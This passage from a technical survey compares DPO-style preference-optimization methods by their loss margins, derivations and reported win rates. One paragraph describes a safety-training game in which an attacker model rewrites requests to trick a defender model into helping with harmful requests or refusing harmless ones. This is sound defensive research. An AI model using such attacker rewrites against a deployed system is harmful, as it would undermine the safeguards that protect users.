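Setting $\rho = 0$ gives online IPO, and at $\rho = 1$ every competing response comes from the reference policy. When training converges, the blended policy is the Nash equilibrium of the same game with $\tau/(1-\rho)$ in place of $\tau$, so at $\rho = 0.25$ it behaves as if the regularisation were a third stronger.

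Sampling exactly from the blend would require a sum over all possible responses, so Calandriello and colleagues mix the two models' log-probabilities one token at a time. They tried $\rho$ at 0.125 and 0.25 and could not distinguish the result from online IPO, which won 51.5% of the head-to-head comparisons.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) applies IPO-MD to safety training. An attacker model rewrites a request, and a defender model answers it. The defender should help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. The attacker wins if it gets the defender to do the reverse, so it can't succeed just by provoking gibberish. A judge model compares pairs of answers, and the attacker and defender train on its choices at the same time. This adds a game between attacker and defender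 to the one between copies of a policy.

Their IPO-MD variant replaces the logistic loss with the squared one and doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. It draws responses from a running average of the model's own past weights instead of the blend with the reference. This affects the margin because the running average would converge to the policy if the policy stopped changing, whereas a blend with the reference would always keep some of the reference's behaviour. The average therefore slows changes in $\mu$ but doesn't tie it to the reference.

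Paulus and colleagues also combine the averaged model with the DPO loss, and present this version as their main algorithm. They report that training is much more stable when responses are drawn from an averaged model rather than the current one. Since this benefit doesn't require the squared loss, it can't be attributed to a bounded margin.

### Margins set pair by pair

Several methods from 2024 to 2026 adapt the DPO loss to each pair, using a reward model, raters' statements of how strongly they preferred the winner, or an estimate of uncertainty. Many of them fit the form

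$$w\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\tau h - m)/q}\big)$$

where $w$ is a weight, $m$ an offset and $q$ a scale, all fixed before the policy trains on the pair. The slope is

$$-\frac{w\tau}{q}\;\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\tau h - m}{q}\right)$$

For any positive weight and scale, this is negative at every finite margin. These methods can make the margins of some pairs grow faster than others, but with one label per pair, the optimal margin is infinite for every pair.

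#### Weights from a reward model

*Margin Adaptive DPO* trains a reward model first and changes only $w$. The weights are meant to strengthen the signal from pairs with a small reward gap and weaken it for pairs with a large one. According to the paper, with unlimited labels and a perfect reward model, the optimal $\tau h$ is the true gap times a coefficient that is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. Each pair would then have a finite target.

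For large gaps, a safeguard in the method undoes this. To keep gradients stable, the method gives a weight of 1 to any label that strongly contradicts the reward model's scores. Suppose the true gap is 8, the cutoff for a large gap is 7, and the coefficient is 0.5, so the intended target is 4. Labels for the better response get a weight of 0.98 and the rare labels for the worse one get a weight of 1, so the balance between them hardly changes. The optimum is about 8.0, almost the same as DPO's.

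The method nevertheless beat DPO by 31 to 35 percentage points (wins minus losses) and IPO by 65 to 68 points on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Most of the gain came from the weights on small gaps. A version with only those weights beat the starting model by 80 to 83 points, compared with 48 to 52 for a version that only weakened large gaps and 42 to 45 for DPO.

These weights probably help by making training largely ignore labels that conflict with the reward model. With a coefficient of 4, a label gets a weight of 1.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, but 0.003 if it scores the chosen response 2 points lower. This filtering may matter more than any change in the target margin.

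The closest alternative was β-DPO, a 2024 method that adjusts $\tau$ for each batch. It raises $\tau$ when the batch's average margin is high, so the gradient that widens the margin starts to fade at a smaller margin, but it never reaches zero. If the average falls far enough below a threshold, $\tau$ can become negative, and training then favours the rejected responses.

#### Offsets from the strength of a preference

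*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) changes $m$ and $q$. The offset is larger when the rater reported a stronger preference. The scale comes from a small network that predicts, from the prompt, how far earlier DPO-style models fell short of those offsets. In the paper's main version, the offset sets the level that $\tau h$ should exceed, and the scale sets how sharply the loss changes around that level.

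An offset widens the optimal margin. If 80% of raters prefer the first response and every label carries an offset of 1, the optimal margin at $\tau = 0.1$ rises from 13.9 to 21.5. The constrained preference optimization of Yang and colleagues also puts an offset inside the logistic function. They want the policy to rank the chosen response first even where the reference strongly disagrees, and a bounded margin would work against that aim.

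Khorasani and colleagues tested their method on 800 prompts, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their best version, which also divides each response's log-ratio by its length, won 65.3% of comparisons with DPO. Without the learned scale, it won 56.6%. A simpler version with only offsets won 54.8%, though the confidence interval for its gain in average reward included zero. Offsets alone therefore account for less than a third of the gain over DPO. Khorasani and colleagues trained each model with one random seed and did not fully retune the competing methods. In the same test, β-DPO won only 8.7% against DPO, with answers more than twice as long, although it had been the strongest baseline in *Margin Adaptive DPO*. Results for these adaptive methods evidently depend heavily on their settings.

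#### Weights for doubtful labels

Luo and colleagues give each pair a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1 and place it inside the logarithm:

$$-\log\big[w\,\sigma(\tau h) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-\tau h)\big]$$

At $w = 1$ this is the DPO loss. For any $w$ above 1/2 the loss still falls as the margin widens, and below 1/2 it falls as the margin widens in the other direction. The method can therefore weaken or reverse a label's effect, but it doesn't bound the margin. The margins keep growing during training, so Luo and colleagues have to divide them by their typical spread before using them to judge which labels look wrong.

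They also prove a limit on what one label can reveal. Even if the true score difference $d$ on a pair were known, and flipped and correct labels were equally common, a test for whether the label is flipped would be wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

For a response that 80% of raters prefer, that is 20%. On the language model, the method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones.

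Its average win rate was still 54.1% against DPO trained on the original labels, compared with 36.8% for label smoothing. PLC-DPO, which mixes each label with its reversal according to the pair's margin, scored 54.0%. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, so finding the wrong labels can't fully explain its score. The total amount of smoothing can't explain it either. With 10% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO put an average weight of 11% on the reversed labels and scored 53.7%, while uniform smoothing at 10% scored 43.9%. How the correction varies with the margin seems to matter more than its average size.

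#### A bound from uncertainty

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) bound the margin in *LatentCP-DPO*. They train a pilot policy with DPO on part of the labelled data and use another part to measure how often its predictions are wrong. For each new, unlabelled pair, this gives a set of plausible winners, which may contain one response or both. The method, conformal prediction, guarantees that the set contains the true winner with at least a chosen probability, $1-\gamma$, if the new pairs resemble those used to measure the errors.

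The final policy then trains against the worst preference probability consistent with that set. If only one response is a plausible winner, the loss for a positive margin is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\tau h}\big) + \varepsilon\,\tau h$$

Here $\varepsilon = \gamma/\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the true reward gap lies outside the range the method allows for. Since $\log(1+e^{\tau h}) = \tau h + \log(1+e^{-\tau h})$, this loss equals the label-smoothing loss, and the optimal margin is again $\mathrm{logit}(1-\varepsilon)/\tau$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $\gamma = 0.03$ and $\tau = 0.1$, that margin is 22. Unlike ordinary smoothing, the method has a best margin of zero for uncertain pairs, where both responses are plausible winners or the set is empty.

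Liu and colleagues prove that in some cases this caution keeps the policy short of the optimum, however many unlabelled pairs they add, because the bound also restrains preferences that really are strong.

Their main experiments provide little evidence about the pairwise bound, because they use rankings of six responses, with $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\gamma = 0.20$. On pairs, the same values would make $\varepsilon$ two thirds and the optimal margin zero everywhere. With Qwen3-8B, the method predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. At the same target coverage, its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average.
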